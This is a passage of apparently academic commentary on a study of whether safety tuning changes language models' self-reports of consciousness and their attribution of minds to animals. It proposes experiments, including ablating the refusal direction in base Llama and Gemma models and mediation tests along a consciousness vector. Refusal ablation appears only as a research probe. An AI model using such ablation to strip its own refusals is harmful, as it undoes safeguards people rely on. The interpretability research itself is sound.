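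Tuning also does not always suppress models' claims to have a mind. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions and found that, on average, tuning barely changed how much the models suppressed such claims. Among tuned models, the larger ones suppressed them more. Kim and colleagues tested three models, which is too few to show what tuning usually does.

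Kim and colleagues suggest that safety training may affect the model's other beliefs by changing its view of its own consciousness, but they say they haven't tested whether that view is a causal mediator. The two interventions might raise ratings of animals through separate mechanisms, or through a shared one unrelated to consciousness.

### Experiments that would decide

The most direct experiment would be to train three groups of copies of a base model. The first would learn to refuse harmful requests from examples that never mention minds, the second would learn to deny its own consciousness, and the third would train on neutral answers of the same length and style. If the first group then attributed less mind to animals than the third, learning to refuse would have caused the change. If only the second group did, learning to deny consciousness would have caused it.

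Several easier tests would narrow the possibilities. Kim and colleagues have the base version of Llama-3-8B, so they could remove the refusal direction from it and ask it about minds in a format a base model can complete. If the ratings rose as much as in the tuned model, tuning would not have created the link. The same test could be run on both Gemma models, including the one with the largest effects, because Google has released their base versions.

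The control questions for the geometric comparison should vary the kind of trait separately from the answer an assistant would normally give. An assistant would affirm that humans have emotions and that robots are durable, and deny that mountains have free will or that cheetahs have wheels. If tuning made mind attribution in general oppose safety, the direction built from human emotions should move like the one built from mountains' free will. If the expected answer matters instead, the human-emotions direction should move like the one built from robots' durability.

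Reversed questions, such as to what extent a cheetah lacks emotions, would test whether the model tends to agree regardless of content. Some of the data already exist, because the survey includes both "I'm always optimistic about my future" and "I hardly ever expect things to go my way". A more optimistic model would agree more with the first and less with the second, while a model more inclined to agree would agree more with both.

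One could test for mediation by removing the refusal direction while holding the activations' component along the consciousness vector at its original value in the later layers. If ratings of animals still rose as much, the rise probably would not depend on the model's claims about its own consciousness.
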